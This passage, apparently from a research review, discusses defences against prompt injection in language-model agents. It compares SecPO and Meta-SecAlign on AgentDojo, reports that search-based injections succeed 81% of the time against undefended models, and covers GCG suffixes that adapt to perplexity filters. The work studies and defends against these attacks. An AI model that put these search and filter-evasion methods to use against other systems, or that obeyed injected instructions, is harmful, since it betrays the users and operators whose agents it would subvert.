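*Claudini* argues that a defence should not be considered robust until it has withstood this kind of automated attack. That is a sensible minimum for a defence meant to stop suffixes, since agents can now do much of the work of adapting the search. But an agent that only improves suffix searches would not have found the prompt that broke R2D2.

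### Training on stronger attacks

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried to repair Meta-SecAlign, which two of them had helped to build. For each training example, another language model had 240 tries at writing an injection, and they trained the model on the best one. They also changed the training loss. The old loss kept the model close to the original model's behaviour on documents with injections, but the original model obeyed those injections. The new loss keeps it close to the original model's answers to the same documents without the injections.

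The table shows success rates (%) on AgentDojo for three versions of Qwen3.6-27B:

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign training | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Search with up to 800 tries | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |

Meta-SecAlign's training seemed to solve most of the problem when tested with the fixed injection, but it made almost no difference against the search. SecPO did much better, although its 8.8% attack success rate is based on only seven successes in 80 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. The result is more convincing because the search used a different method from the one in training, but both methods produce readable text.

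Chen and colleagues also tried perturbing embeddings, which takes less compute. In six versions of the experiment, fixed injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on ordinary text. In one version, the model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell from 46.5% to 25.9%. They concluded that the method didn't help. But they tested these models only on fixed injections, which training on ordinary text already handles well, so the experiment doesn't show whether perturbing embeddings would help against a search-based attack.

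Chen and colleagues excluded suffix attacks from their threat model because the attacker wouldn't have the weights and a perplexity filter could catch the text. Boreiko and colleagues weakened the second reason by finding that suffixes can adapt to a filter. Chen and colleagues still tested GCG on a smaller Llama model. It succeeded 15.4% of the time when they trained the model with the new loss alone, and 5.8% when they also trained it on the stronger readable injections. Training on readable attacks seems to give some protection against unreadable ones. But they used the 2023 version of GCG, and a better search might find more weaknesses in SecPO. The agents' algorithms in *Claudini* succeeded on 84% to 92% of tasks against the eight-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign.
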